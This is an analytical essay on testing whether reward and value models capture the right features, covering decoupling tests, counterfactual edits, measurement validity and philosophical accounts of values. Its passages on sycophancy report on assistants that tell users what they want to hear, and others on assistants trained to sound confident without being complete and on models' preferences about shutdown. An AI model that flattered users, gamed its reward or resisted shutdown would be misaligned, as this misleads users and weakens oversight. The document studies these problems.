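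Even this wouldn't show that preferences have several dimensions. To show that, researchers would need to find groups that make different trade-offs. For example, one group might accept a longer reply to avoid a mildly toxic one, while another might not. A single ranking by overall quality can't reproduce both patterns. Fitting individual weights is one way to look for such differences, but it hardly improved accuracy in the Community Alignment data.

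### What a poor fit can reveal

In the weak test above, success raised belief in F by about one percentage point, but failure would have lowered it by ten. Success was likely under either hypothesis, so it carried little information, whereas failure would have been surprising. Weak tests have this asymmetry, but with the experts' replies, success and failure move belief by similar amounts.

*Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021), an older robotics study, shows how a poor fit can help. The researchers asked 15 licensed drivers to choose between simulated manoeuvres. The usual model has four hand-written features: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading straight and avoiding collisions. The researchers used a small neural network to learn one more feature from each driver's choices, then tested both models on 75 new pairs. The extra feature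 raised accuracy by 2 to 21 percentage points for 14 of the 15 drivers. A two-point gain is only one or two answers, so it means little for an individual driver, but improvement in 14 of 15 drivers would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.001).

So the four features had missed something, though not necessarily a value. One driver's learned feature peaked sharply when the car pointed straight down the road, but heading was already one of the four features. The hand-written version used the sine of the car's angle, which falls only from 1 to 0.985 when the car is ten degrees off course. This driver may have cared about small deviations that barely changed the hand-written feature. As Duhem's argument implies, a poor fit shows that something in the model is wrong, but not which part.

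The drivers with small gains were mostly those whose choices the four features already predicted well. Katz and colleagues infer from this good fit that the features were adequate for those drivers. The test was weak, though, because the researchers had generated the manoeuvres by optimising different weightings of the same four features. A driver who also cared about signalling before a lane change, for example, could not have shown it by choosing between these pairs of manoeuvres.

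### Friedman's defence of prediction

Some people would say that none of this matters as long as the predictions are good. The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known version of this view in a 1953 essay, which Picchio examines in *When the “Realism of Assumptions” Mattered*. Friedman held that economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts what it is meant to predict, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. For example, a theory might predict where leaves grow on a tree by assuming that each leaf calculates how to get the most sunlight. Friedman didn't count it against the theory that leaves don't calculate. Similarly, a theory might predict an expert billiards player's shots by assuming that the player works out the angles from formulas.

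On this view, people only have to choose as if they were adding up kindness and candour, which is all that Hoffman claimed for a paramorphic model. But the view doesn't let us infer from a good fit that the model has the right features. Friedman accepted that infinitely many hypotheses are consistent with any finite set of facts, and that the choice among them is partly arbitrary. A builder who follows Friedman can keep using the model, but has to stop claiming that its features are the ones people respond to.

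The philosopher Daniel Hausman replies with the example of a used car. A buyer who wants only a car that drives safely, economically and comfortably would look under the bonnet as well as taking a road test, because a short drive covers few of the conditions the car will meet. Likewise, someone who cares only about prediction still has a reason to check the model's features if the model will be used on new kinds of options.

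Picchio argues that Friedman's own work supports this reply. In the 1960s, many economists relied on the Phillips curve, a relationship in which unemployment was lower when inflation was higher. It seemed to predict well, at least in the short run. But in a lecture published in 1968, Friedman attacked what it assumed about workers' expectations. He argued that if a government kept inflation high to reduce unemployment, workers would come to expect the inflation and demand higher wages, and the benefit would disappear. When the United States had high inflation and high unemployment together in the 1970s, economists who had looked only at the curve's past predictions had no warning.

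### Success in varied conditions

Accurate prediction is stronger evidence that a model uses the right features when it holds up in very different conditions, because that success would be a remarkable coincidence if the features were wrong. Suppose F reaches 80% accuracy in five settings, and its chance of doing so in each is 0.9 if F is right and 0.5 if the rival is. If the settings are independent, the likelihood ratio is 0.9⁵/0.5⁵, or about 19, which raises the probability that F is right from 50% to 95%. If the settings are so alike that success in one guarantees success in the rest, the ratio is only 1.8, and the probability rises to 64%.

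Agreement between different methods can support a model in the same way. Wixted and Mickes (2010), in *Useful scientific theories are useful*, discuss a memory experiment in which people rated, on a 20-point scale, how confident they were that they had seen an item before. Ratings for new items varied about 0.80 times as much as ratings for old ones. The researchers had found essentially the same ratio by fitting a model in which memory strength follows two bell curves to the pattern of correct and false recognitions. Wixted and Mickes argue that the match increases confidence in the model. This agreement is better evidence than a second good fit of the same kind, though both ratios come from one experiment.

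The coincidence argument is sound when the test conditions would have exposed a rival explanation, but builders can't assume that they would. Equivalent feature sets fit every choice equally well, so varying the choices can't distinguish them. A proxy such as confident tone can predict preferences in medicine, cooking and law if knowledgeable writers tend to sound sure in all three. Earth-centred astronomy predicted the positions of the planets for centuries, nearly as well as the Copernican system that replaced it.

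### Three uses for a value model

Friedman's view works best when a company only wants to predict choices like those in its data. Suppose it wants to know which of two drafts its users will prefer next month. A model that uses confident tone to predict their choices, and is right 77% of the time, is useful for this whether or not users care about tone. The company needs to keep testing the model on recent choices, because the users, the questions or the way the drafts are written may change. As long as the model keeps predicting well in those tests, the company can leave open which features are the right ones.

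How far a company can trust a proxy depends on how hard it optimises against the model. Suppose confident tone and completeness correlate at 0.9 across an assistant's ordinary drafts, and both follow bell curves. If the company generates ten drafts and sends the most confident one, completeness rises by about 1.39 standard deviations on average. Sending the most complete draft would raise it by 1.54, so selecting by tone achieves most of the possible gain.

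Training the assistant to score highly is riskier, because it may learn to sound confident without giving fuller answers. The correlation between confidence and completeness would then fall. If it reached zero, choosing the most confident draft would no longer make answers more complete, even though the value model would still be 77% accurate on the old comparisons. The Phillips curve relationship weakened in a similar way when policymakers acted on it. Oprea and Bâra's review of earlier work notes that high accuracy on familiar data doesn't guarantee good results after training. Reward models with similar benchmark scores can also differ sharply on unfamiliar replies. A company that trains on a model's scores therefore needs evidence about the features, or fresh human judgments of the replies that training produces.

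Accuracy helps least with explaining or correcting the model's decisions. Oprea and Bâra use SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word adds to a score, on a reply that advises someone to try deep breaths instead of drinking when stressed. The word "alcohol" contributes +0.72, far more than any other word they report. They suggest that the word raises the score because the reply uses it in a helpful context. That may be right, but the +0.72 describes the model's score and would be the same whatever the annotators had been thinking.

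Correcting a model requires knowing which feature is at fault. Suppose a company wants its assistant to admit doubt more often, so it removes the penalty on a feature labelled "uncertainty" in a model trained on HH-RLHF. If that feature mostly tracks replies that deflect the question, the assistant will become more evasive without becoming more candid about what it doesn't know. The feature would have contributed just as much to the model's accuracy whatever it was called.

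## Which tests can separate feature sets that fit equally well?

In the earlier example, the completeness and confident-tone models had similar accuracy (80% and 77%) because the two features favoured the same reply in 95% of pairs. If the builder tests the same models with the same people, but only on pairs where the features disagree, the completeness model scores 80% and the tone model 20%. The gap widens because this test leaves out the pairs on which both models pick the same reply and so are right or wrong together.

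### Decoupling tests

A decoupling test uses options in which features that went together in the earlier data now point to different choices. To separate completeness from tone, each pair would contain a complete but hesitant reply and a confident but incomplete one.

The test can also detect a mixture of the two. Suppose people pick the favoured reply 80% of the time when the features agree. The table shows how often they would pick the more complete reply, depending on what they respond to.

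| What people respond to | Ordinary pairs | Decoupled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness only | 80% | 80% |
| Both, with equal weight | 78.5% | 50% |
| Confident tone only | 77% | 20% |

People who chose at random would split evenly on the ordinary pairs as well as the decoupled ones, so an even split on only the decoupled pairs doesn't indicate random choice. A 16 to 4 split in favour of completeness on 20 decoupled pairs is about 47 times as likely if people respond only to completeness as it is if they weigh both features equally.

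The builder can search existing data for pairs like these or have someone write them. Pairs found in existing data may be unusual in other ways, since experts probably hesitate most on hard questions. Written pairs give more control but can introduce new differences. For example, hesitant replies tend to be longer, so people who seem to prefer completeness might just prefer length. Either way, a decoupling test only separates the features that the builder thought to decouple.

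### The Deep Value Benchmark

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same design to study how language models interpret someone's choices. In one case, a user choosing software to analyse contracts always prefers a tool that avoids harming people and adapts to its users over one that corrects its past errors and behaves the same way for everyone. The test question then swaps the styles, so that the harm-avoiding tool behaves the same way for everyone and the error-correcting tool adapts to its users. A language model that has inferred the value will predict that the user chooses the harm-avoiding tool, while one that has inferred the style will predict the error-correcting tool.

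The researchers took 11 values from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. They paired these with 20 contrasts in style and set the choices in eight fields, such as healthcare and finance, which gave 400 combinations. For each combination, the language model saw 5, 20 or 40 examples in which value and style were perfectly correlated. It then answered ten test questions at each number of examples, 12,000 in all.

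Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta chose the option that matched the value 30% of the time on average, and each did so less than half the time. The average was 31% after five examples and 30% after forty, as one would expect with confounded features, because the fortieth example is as ambiguous as the first. Telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the average to 33%, and having them reason step by step lowered it to 25%. All nine models date from April 2025 or earlier, and there seem to be no published results for newer ones, so the 30% may well be out of date.

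Three studies with human participants checked the materials:

- 28 people rated whether each contrast was a matter of shallow preference or deep values. For the style contrasts that the researchers kept, and leaving out undecided answers, the ratings matched the intended classification 91% of the time.
- 20 people learned which of two values a user preferred and predicted the user's choice. They picked the option with that value in 91% of 200 trials.
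- 21 people matched descriptions of the options to the intended combinations of value and style, and were right in 98% of 210 trials.

The 91% in the prediction study is better evidence that the values were recognisable than the 98%, because participants in the prediction study knew only the value, whereas people could have matched each description by its style alone. None of the three studies gave people the same task as the models, so they don't show how often a person would rely on the value after seeing the same examples.

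One can also object to calling the value-based answer correct, because both readings fit every example perfectly and the user is fictional, so there is no further fact about what the user cared about. The scoring is based on the assumption that people care more about avoiding harm than about whether software adapts to them. That is a reasonable guess about most people, but someone shopping for software might care a lot about style. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that going by the value isn't always reasonable, and suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw scores. They also point out that the models stayed well below 50% when the instructions removed the ambiguity.

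The benchmark therefore measures which features a language model favours when the data are consistent with more than one choice. The test of completeness against tone instead uses real readers, whose choices can show which feature they respond to. The benchmark still gives builders a reason not to replace those readers with a language model, since it might favour style where people would not.

### Editing one feature at a time

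A builder can take one reply, change a single feature and see whether people's choices change, instead of looking for two replies that already differ in the right way. If the choices don't change, people weren't responding to that feature, at least in replies like this one.

Changing only one thing about a text is hard. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls perfect edits intractable and uses a language model's rewrites as approximations. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, show how such approximations can mislead. They had GPT-4o change whether film reviews began with a vowel, which a reward model should ignore. One review began with a vowel, was full of typos and got a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening but also fixed the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. Someone who compared the two versions would conclude that starting with a vowel lowers a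 review's reward by two points.

The researchers solve this by rewriting the review a second time to restore the original feature. The new version began with a vowel again but had no typos, and its reward was also −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero, which is almost certainly right. When the researchers added more typos to the reviews that began with vowels, the estimate from a single rewrite got steadily worse, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero.

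This correction makes a large difference for real reward models. The usual method, which compares average rewards for replies with and without a feature, gave much larger effects for length than the double rewrite did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of that method.

The correction works if the unwanted changes are similar in both directions and affect the reward independently of the feature. The first condition could easily fail for honesty. Adding honest doubt will probably lengthen a reply and removing it will shorten one, so the difference in length won't cancel. The builder would have to check the length of the rewrites and perhaps ask for versions of equal length.

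Edits can also test features that shouldn't matter. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that a reward model's scores changed with demographic details in the prompt that were irrelevant to the task. But scoring edits with a reward model only shows what affects that model's scores. To learn what affects people's choices, the builder has to show them the edited replies. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, ask people which features mattered to a choice, then create extra training data by swapping the other features and assuming the choice would stay the same. Showing people some of the swapped pairs would test that assumption.

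### Does the name fit the feature?

A behaviour can predict which reply a reward model scores higher even if adding or removing that behaviour doesn't change the score as expected. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o read pairs of replies and name behaviours that a reward model might be rewarding. They tested each behaviour by adding it to the lower-scoring reply, which should raise its reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring reply, which should lower it. Across three reward models, the named behaviours correctly predicted the preferred reply 75–79% of the time, but passed the edit test in both directions only 35–38% of the time.

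Some of those failures may come from clumsy rewriting. The names themselves were also part of the problem, because the share that passed both ways rose to 38–48% when the researchers trained other language models on the results of such edits. The gap between the two figures is a reason to distrust a feature name validated only by how well it predicts.

A simpler check is to give people the name and its definition, hide the scores, and ask which of two replies has more of the quality. Movva and colleagues did something similar with a language model as the judge. The check is much stronger if it includes pairs where a rival name would favor the other reply. Suppose that in 100 pairs, the reply judged more honest sounds less sure. If the "honesty" score is higher for that reply in only 30 of them, "confident tone" is the better name, however well the score matches the judgments on other pairs.

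A feature's definition matters as much as its name. Reber and colleagues note that an instruction to make a reply "more helpful" produces different edits from an instruction to make it more helpful by adding relevant information, so the two test different features. If a feature fails a test of whether it matches its name, that is evidence against the label but not against the feature's usefulness as a predictor.

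### Measuring the same value in different ways

Campbell and Fiske's multitrait–multimethod table shows all the correlations together. The one below uses invented numbers for the earlier example, in which a language model's honesty scores correlated more strongly with the judges' confidence scores than with their honesty scores. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Language model: honesty | Language model: confidence | Judges: honesty | Judges: confidence |
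|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model: honesty | (0.90) | | | |
| Language model: confidence | 0.75 | (0.90) | | |
| Judges: honesty | 0.35 | 0.20 | (0.80) | |
| Judges: confidence | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.15 | (0.85) |

The language model's honesty score is closest to its own confidence score (0.75). The model measures confidence fairly well, since its confidence score correlates at 0.70 with the judges'.

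Elsewhere in the table, the judges' two scores correlate at only 0.15, so honesty and confidence vary separately in these replies, and the language model is failing to tell them apart. If the judges' scores had also correlated at 0.75, the problem might lie in the replies, and the builder would need new ones before drawing any conclusion about the scorer. The table can't reveal a flaw that both methods share, such as judges who are also swayed by tone.

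According to *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026), researchers who measure the preferences of AI systems have largely skipped this step. Several groups had built prompt formats for eliciting preferences, but they checked each kind of format only against itself. Hung presented the same 15 outcomes, including shutdown and the loss of memory between conversations, to eight language models in five formats.

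Similar formats agreed closely. The ranking of outcomes from forced choices correlated at 0.99 with the ranking from asking models to predict their own forced choices. Two formats that asked how much of a bad outcome a model would accept before giving up points correlated with each other at 0.86. But the forced choices correlated with those two formats at only −0.29 and 0.01. With only 15 outcomes, the true correlation behind the 0.01 could be anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5. Even 0.5 would be poor agreement between two measures of the same preference.

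Hung also estimated that 87.6% of what distinguished one model's preferences from another's depended on the format, compared with an average of 27.8% in simulated data where the format had no effect. That estimate covers only five of the eight models, because the other three gave too many unusable answers. Asking each question ten times instead of five would raise the reliability of a model's ranking only from 0.35 to 0.38, while using ten formats instead of five would raise it to 0.52. These results are about AI systems, and people may be more consistent. They still show how a researcher could collect thousands of orderly answers in one format and learn little about the answers they would get in another.

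### Predicting choices before collecting them

A model that has learned what people respond to should also predict choices from people or in formats it wasn't fitted to. To test this, the builder fixes the features and weights, writes down the predictions, and only then collects the choices. A builder who sees the choices first can too easily adjust a feature's definition until it fits.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) applies a demanding version of this test to language models. It infers a model's beliefs from its behaviour under two of three ways of framing a task, then predicts its behaviour under the third. It also holds out subject areas, both alone and together with a framing. For the most capable models, the predictions accounted for roughly 60–80% of the variation in behaviour.

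A successful prediction also needs a baseline. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tests whether language models can predict their own behaviour by comparing their predictions with ones made without consulting the model, such as predictions based on how other models behave. Leading models had become better at predicting how AI assistants behave in general, but not at identifying which tendencies were their own. Without the baseline, their success might have been mistaken for self-knowledge. Similarly, suppose a value model fitted to engineers' choices predicts nurses' choices with 78% accuracy. If a model that leaves out honesty does equally well on the nurses, the result is no evidence for the honesty feature.

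Changing the question format can reveal problems that collecting data from more people would not. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that language models choose coherently among economic options but respond to features of the question format that should be irrelevant. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* found biases in open-ended answers that forced-choice tests had missed. A builder could fit a model to people's choices between two replies, then test whether it predicts how people rate replies one at a time.

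A failed prediction is harder to interpret, because nurses might respond to the same features as engineers but weigh them differently. The builder should therefore say in advance which failures would count against the feature and which only against its weight. If nurses prefer the more honest reply by a smaller margin than predicted, the weight is probably wrong for them. If making replies more honest doesn't affect their choices, they probably don't respond to the feature.

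### Choosing the most useful comparison

Most comparisons tell a builder almost nothing about which of two rival models is right. The value of a comparison can be calculated before anyone answers it. Suppose one model gives a probability p that people will choose reply A, the other gives q, and the builder thinks the two models are equally likely to be right. The expected information from one answer, in bits, is:

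H((p + q)/2) − [H(p) + H(q)]/2

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures how uncertain the answer is. If both models give A an 80% chance, the expected information is zero. If one gives 80% and the other 20%, it is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. With completeness and tone, only one ordinary pair in twenty is of this useful kind, so an ordinary pair yields 0.014 bits on average, a twentieth as much as a decoupled one.

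*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applies the same principle to teaching robots. For example, a person might show a robot how to carry a cup of coffee but pay little attention to how close the cup comes to people nearby. The robot estimates which features the demonstrations taught well, which they left unclear and which are irrelevant. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it inferred about the unclear ones and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then picks the comparison with the highest expected information, usually one between two movements that differ on an unclear feature.

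In simulations, this produced behaviour that scored 13% higher than a standard method after five comparisons and 11% higher after ten. In a study with 12 people, the new starting assumptions and a message telling people which feature to focus on each improved what the robot learned from ten comparisons. But the participants had been told the robot's goals, and the researchers gave the system the correct list of unclear features, so the study doesn't test how well the method finds features that nobody has listed.

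The message would also be a problem for a builder trying to find out what people care about, because someone told to focus on distance will probably give it more weight than usual. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. A builder can borrow the method for choosing pairs but should leave out the message.

The formula also shows that no test on choices can separate equivalent feature sets, such as kindness and candour versus their sum and difference. For these sets, p always equals q, so the expected information is always zero. For the same reason, choices can't distinguish the two people who always agreed about kidney patients but decided in different ways. And even if choices proved that people respond to a feature, they wouldn't settle whether it ought to count.

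### A protocol for honesty

Suppose a builder wants to claim that a feature measures honesty and that readers prefer honest replies. The steps below use the earlier definition of honesty, which covers both what the writer believes and how sure they are. The numbers are illustrative.

1. **Fix the definition and list the rivals.** The builder writes down the definition and the most plausible alternatives, such as confident tone, accuracy and completeness. Ten people then apply the definition to 50 pairs of replies, with notes on what each writer knew. *Counts against the feature:* they often disagree about which reply is more honest, which would make the claim too vague to test.

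2. **Score replies whose honesty is known.** Writers who know the answer to a question write one sincere reply and one meant to mislead, and try to sound equally sure in both. *Counts against it:* the score is higher for the sincere reply in only 52 of 100 pairs, about what guessing would achieve.

3. **Edit the replies.** One example from He and colleagues concerns a computer model whose accuracy should be around 70% after an update. They add a claim of "roughly 80–90% confidence" that the result will stay close to this estimate. Nothing in the question supports that figure, so the edit makes the reply look more candid without making it so. *Counts against it:* the honesty score rises after edits like this one, or stays the same when an editor removes a doubt that the writer really had.

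4. **Compare methods.** Judges who know what evidence the writers had rate the replies for honesty and for confidence. *Counts against it:* the feature correlates more closely with the judges' confidence ratings than with their honesty ratings.

5. **Let readers choose between decoupled replies.** Each pair contains an honest reply that sounds unsure and a misleading one that sounds sure, matched for length and completeness, on questions where readers can check the facts. *Counts against the claim about readers:* they choose the misleading reply in 70 of 100 pairs.

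6. **Predict the choices of new readers.** The builder fixes the weights and predicts how a different group, such as librarians, will rate single replies. *Counts against it:* a model without the honesty feature predicts the ratings equally well.

The order of the steps matters because steps 1 to 4 test whether the score measures honesty, and steps 5 and 6 test whether readers respond to honesty. If the score fails step 2 or 3, the builder should rename or repair it before going on, because its weight would not measure how much readers value honesty. If it passes the first four steps but fails the fifth, it may still be a good measure of honesty, and the builder has learned that readers tend to choose replies that mislead them.

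## If the features explain people's choices, are they the right values?

Suppose a feature passes every test described so far. The score measures what its label refers to, people's choices change when an editor changes that feature alone, and the predictions hold for new people and new question formats. The builder then knows that people respond to the feature. To conclude that an assistant or a hospital ought to serve it, the builder needs a further premise:

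1. People respond to this feature when they choose.
2. If people respond to a feature when they choose, it ought to count.
3. So this feature ought to count.

Evidence about choices can support premise 1, but premise 2 is a moral claim and is false as stated. Suppose people pick the reply on the left slightly more often, and a builder confirms this by swapping the replies. Position then explains some of their choices, but it doesn't justify any of them, because being on the left doesn't make a reply better. A feature can also matter when nobody responds to it. The safety of medical advice, for example, matters a great deal to readers who can't judge it.

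So premise 2 must be narrowed, for example to informed choices or choices that people stand by. Reply position is an easy case because nobody would mistake it for a value, but agreement with the user is a harder one.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the habit of seeking people's approval in unwanted ways, such as telling them what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, built a value model to find out whether preference data rewarded it. They used 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. The language model Claude 2 proposed properties that might affect which reply people preferred, and the researchers merged those with similar meanings, leaving about two dozen, including "truthful", "funny" and "authoritative". For each property, GPT-4 judged whether reply A had more of it (+1), reply B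 had more (−1) or neither did (0).

A Bayesian logistic regression then estimated the weights. It works like ordinary logistic regression but starts from the assumption that each weight is probably close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative. It then updates that assumption using the recorded choices and gives a range of plausible values for each weight.

The model correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, reached about 72%. With 1,000 held-out pairs, the margin of error is nearly three points, so the short list of features did about as well as the large network. Many builders would take that as good evidence for the list.

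A single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by up to about six percentage points, from 50% to 56% (a weight of about 0.24). Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among the most predictive features. It stayed near the top when the researchers dropped a sixth of the data at a time or left out other features, although an authoritative tone sometimes predicted more. Truthful replies also did better, other things being equal. The fitted model therefore has positive weights on both truth and agreement with the user, and nothing in it shows that truth is a value while favoring agreement is a weakness.

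However, the agreement feature covers more than flattery. GPT-4 had to pick the reply that agreed better with the user's preferences, beliefs and biases. There is nothing wrong with matching a user's preferences by, for example, giving them a vegetarian recipe when they ask for one.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separate the two by asking whether agreement was appropriate. A language model graded replies on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly validating them, and judged whether the user's claim was valid. The table covers three data sets, including Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called. The last column excludes ties.

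| Data set | Preferred reply agreed more | Equal | Preferred reply agreed less | Wins for the more agreeable reply, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

People favoured agreement only modestly, and often when the user was right. When users made valid factual claims, the more agreeable reply won 14 to 15 percentage points more often than it lost in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The results for invalid claims about moral or personal matters varied much more between datasets. Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. Unlike Sharma and colleagues' regression, these comparisons don't hold other features constant, so some of the gaps may come from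 length or tone.

These results weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches assistants to flatter people. They also make it unclear whether "agreement" is a value. A reply should get credit for acknowledging that someone is right, but not for endorsing their mistake. A model with one weight on agreement must treat both cases the same, and a reward model trained mostly on valid claims could learn to reward agreement in general.

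### Would a more accurate model help?

A more accurate model of people's preferences would reproduce any preference they have for sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a version of this for questions in which the user holds a false belief. They assume that the reward model has unlimited data and no limits on what it can represent, and that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Such a model gives agreeing replies a higher average reward than correcting ones if and only if the average log odds of people choosing the agreeing reply over the correcting one are positive. If people pick the agreeing reply 60% of the time in every such pair, its reward is 0.41 higher. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is a feature of the preferences, not a failure to model them.

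They also tested public reward models on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a previous one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies for each prompt, and the agreeing replies had the higher average reward on about 30–40% of prompts. That doesn't show that annotators caused the problem, because reward models also inherit leanings from their base models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models that had favoured the right answer stopped favouring it in 12% to 87% of cases when the user suggested another, across five reward models and four sets of questions.

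This problem arose in practice in April 2025, when OpenAI released, and soon withdrew, an update that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may together have contributed to the sycophancy.

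The case against counting this sort of agreement as a value rests on its effects on people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic replies rated themselves 25–62% more "in the right", depending on the experiment, and were 10–28% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the source more and were keener to use it again.

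A value model fitted to those ratings would give validation a positive weight, which would accurately reflect what people liked. Whether the effect was harmful is a separate judgment. Calling it harmful seems fairly safe for the imagined disputes, where outsiders had reached a verdict. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

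### What a well-being score has to respect

Psychologists' methods for measuring well-being have a similar gap. In *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, Alexandrova and Haybron (2016) accept construct validation in principle, including the network of predictions that Cronbach and Meehl proposed. They object that, in practice, researchers check the correlations but neglect the philosophy of well-being. Well-being is by definition good for a person, so a measure of it can correlate with other measures as predicted and still leave out what makes well-being good.

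Their main example is the Positive and Negative Affect Scale, a popular questionnaire that asks people how much they feel each of 20 things, such as "alert", "attentive" and "inspired". Joy, sadness, anxiety and peace of mind aren't on the list. The scale's makers started with a long list of English words for moods and removed those that added little, using factor analysis, which finds groups of answers that rise and fall together. A word could stay on the list because its correlations were distinctive, even if the feeling mattered little in anyone's life.

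Better statistics wouldn't necessarily solve this. Alexandrova and Haybron describe research in which people's overall evaluations of their lives tracked material prosperity more closely, while measures of their feelings tracked things like having friends to count on and being treated with respect. Both patterns are plausible for a measure of well-being. Someone who prefers the first measure because it correlates better with income has already assumed that income matters more. Alexandrova and Haybron therefore also require "normative validity", meaning that a measure must respect what is important about the thing it measures. At a minimum, it should count against a measure if no theory of well-being treats what it measures as important.

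The same point applies to features with moral names. An honesty score that penalizes a wrong date as much as a concealed side effect could correlate with judges' ratings as expected, but it would leave out much of why honesty matters. Automatic methods for finding value features also resemble the way the mood scale's makers chose their words, and both can drop a consideration that matters but rarely varies or has no convenient name.

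The argument applies less well to value models in two respects. The number of headings has no moral content, so normative validity doesn't apply to it until a company decides to reward it. And researchers who measure well-being start with something everyone agrees is worth having, whereas the builder of a value model may not know whether a feature is worth having. Testing for normative validity can show that a score measures honesty poorly, but not whether agreement should be on the list of values. Alexandrova and Haybron also acknowledge that philosophers disagree about what matters for well-being. They illustrate their argument with two popular scales but don't measure how common the problem is.

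### Do alignment researchers supply the missing premise?

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values. Even so, 90% treated values as measurable, and 82% used preferences to represent them. Only 9% based values on principles instead.

The researchers started with four papers that each had over 1,000 citations, and used an academic search service to collect 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They sorted these by citation count and discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing. Two of the researchers then read each remaining paper and answered 13 questions about it.

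This sampling method probably raised the 82%. All four starting papers are about training AI on human feedback or about the helpful, honest and harmless assistants this training aims to produce, so papers that cite them are likely to use preferences. The sample also stops in 2024. The 79% is less certain than it looks, because pairs of readers agreed on whether a paper defined values only 75% of the time, not much better than chance when most answers were the same. They agreed more often about measurability (89%) and about preferences versus principles (86%). But the measurability question was whether values could be turned into data with negligible loss of precision, and a researcher can use a rough measure without believing that.

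Even with those allowances, much of this literature seems to go from preferences to values without stating a premise that connects them. One exception is the InstructGPT paper, which is among Smart and colleagues' four starting points. They quote its statement that the method aligns the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly its labellers and researchers, and not to human values more broadly.

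### Someone who disowns the feature

Philosophers have proposed several premises that would justify treating the features that explain people's choices as the right values. These premises differ most clearly over people who reject their own preferences. Suppose a shop owner called Ana rates an assistant's replies about her business plans. When two replies are otherwise alike, she has a 70% chance of picking the one that agrees with her, which gives agreement a weight of 0.85. Editing tests confirm that she responds to agreement. When the builder shows her this result, she is annoyed. She says that she asks for advice to find her mistakes and that agreement shouldn't count.

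### Informed preferences

On one view, what is good for people is whatever they would prefer if they knew the relevant facts and thought carefully. The economist John Harsanyi defended a version of this view in the 1970s that excluded choices based on factual errors or careless reasoning. The view has a lot of merit because Ana knows more about her life than an AI company does, and a company that has to serve her informed preferences can't simply substitute its own aims.

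It also gives predictive accuracy its largest role. If the raters were informed and careful, and the features had passed the earlier tests, a model that predicted their choices would come close to identifying what is good for them. Most preference data don't meet that condition. In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions and had crowd workers compare a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception with one that corrected it. The workers, who couldn't look anything up, tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. They hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so the agreeing replies weren't flattering them. Some of those who preferred the agreeing reply were probably fooled, and a model that predicts their choices is predicting their mistakes.

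The builder could repeat Ana's comparisons with a fact-checker's notes beside each reply. If she now picks the reply that agrees with her only half the time, her old preference depended on missing information, and the builder can discard it. If she still picks it 70% of the time, she has two informed preferences that conflict, one for agreeable replies and one for an assistant that corrects her. Her ratings can't show which is stronger, because she has only chosen between replies. The builder would get better evidence by letting her use each kind of assistant for a month and then keep one.

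A harder problem is that Ana isn't the only person affected. When an assistant tells someone that they needn't apologise, the other person in the dispute has a stake in the answer but didn't rate it. A defender of the view can count that person's preferences too, but no model fitted to the ratings includes them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions antisocial preferences and changing preferences among the known difficulties for this approach, and argues against treating preferences as the basis for what AI systems should do.

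### Reflective endorsement

A second view gives Ana's protest more weight. In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who wants a drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire. The craving explains what the addict does, but in some sense it isn't what the addict stands for. On such views, a preference counts only if the person would endorse it on reflection. Ana doesn't endorse her taste for agreement, so it wouldn't count, even if she keeps it when she knows the facts and the model predicts every choice she makes.

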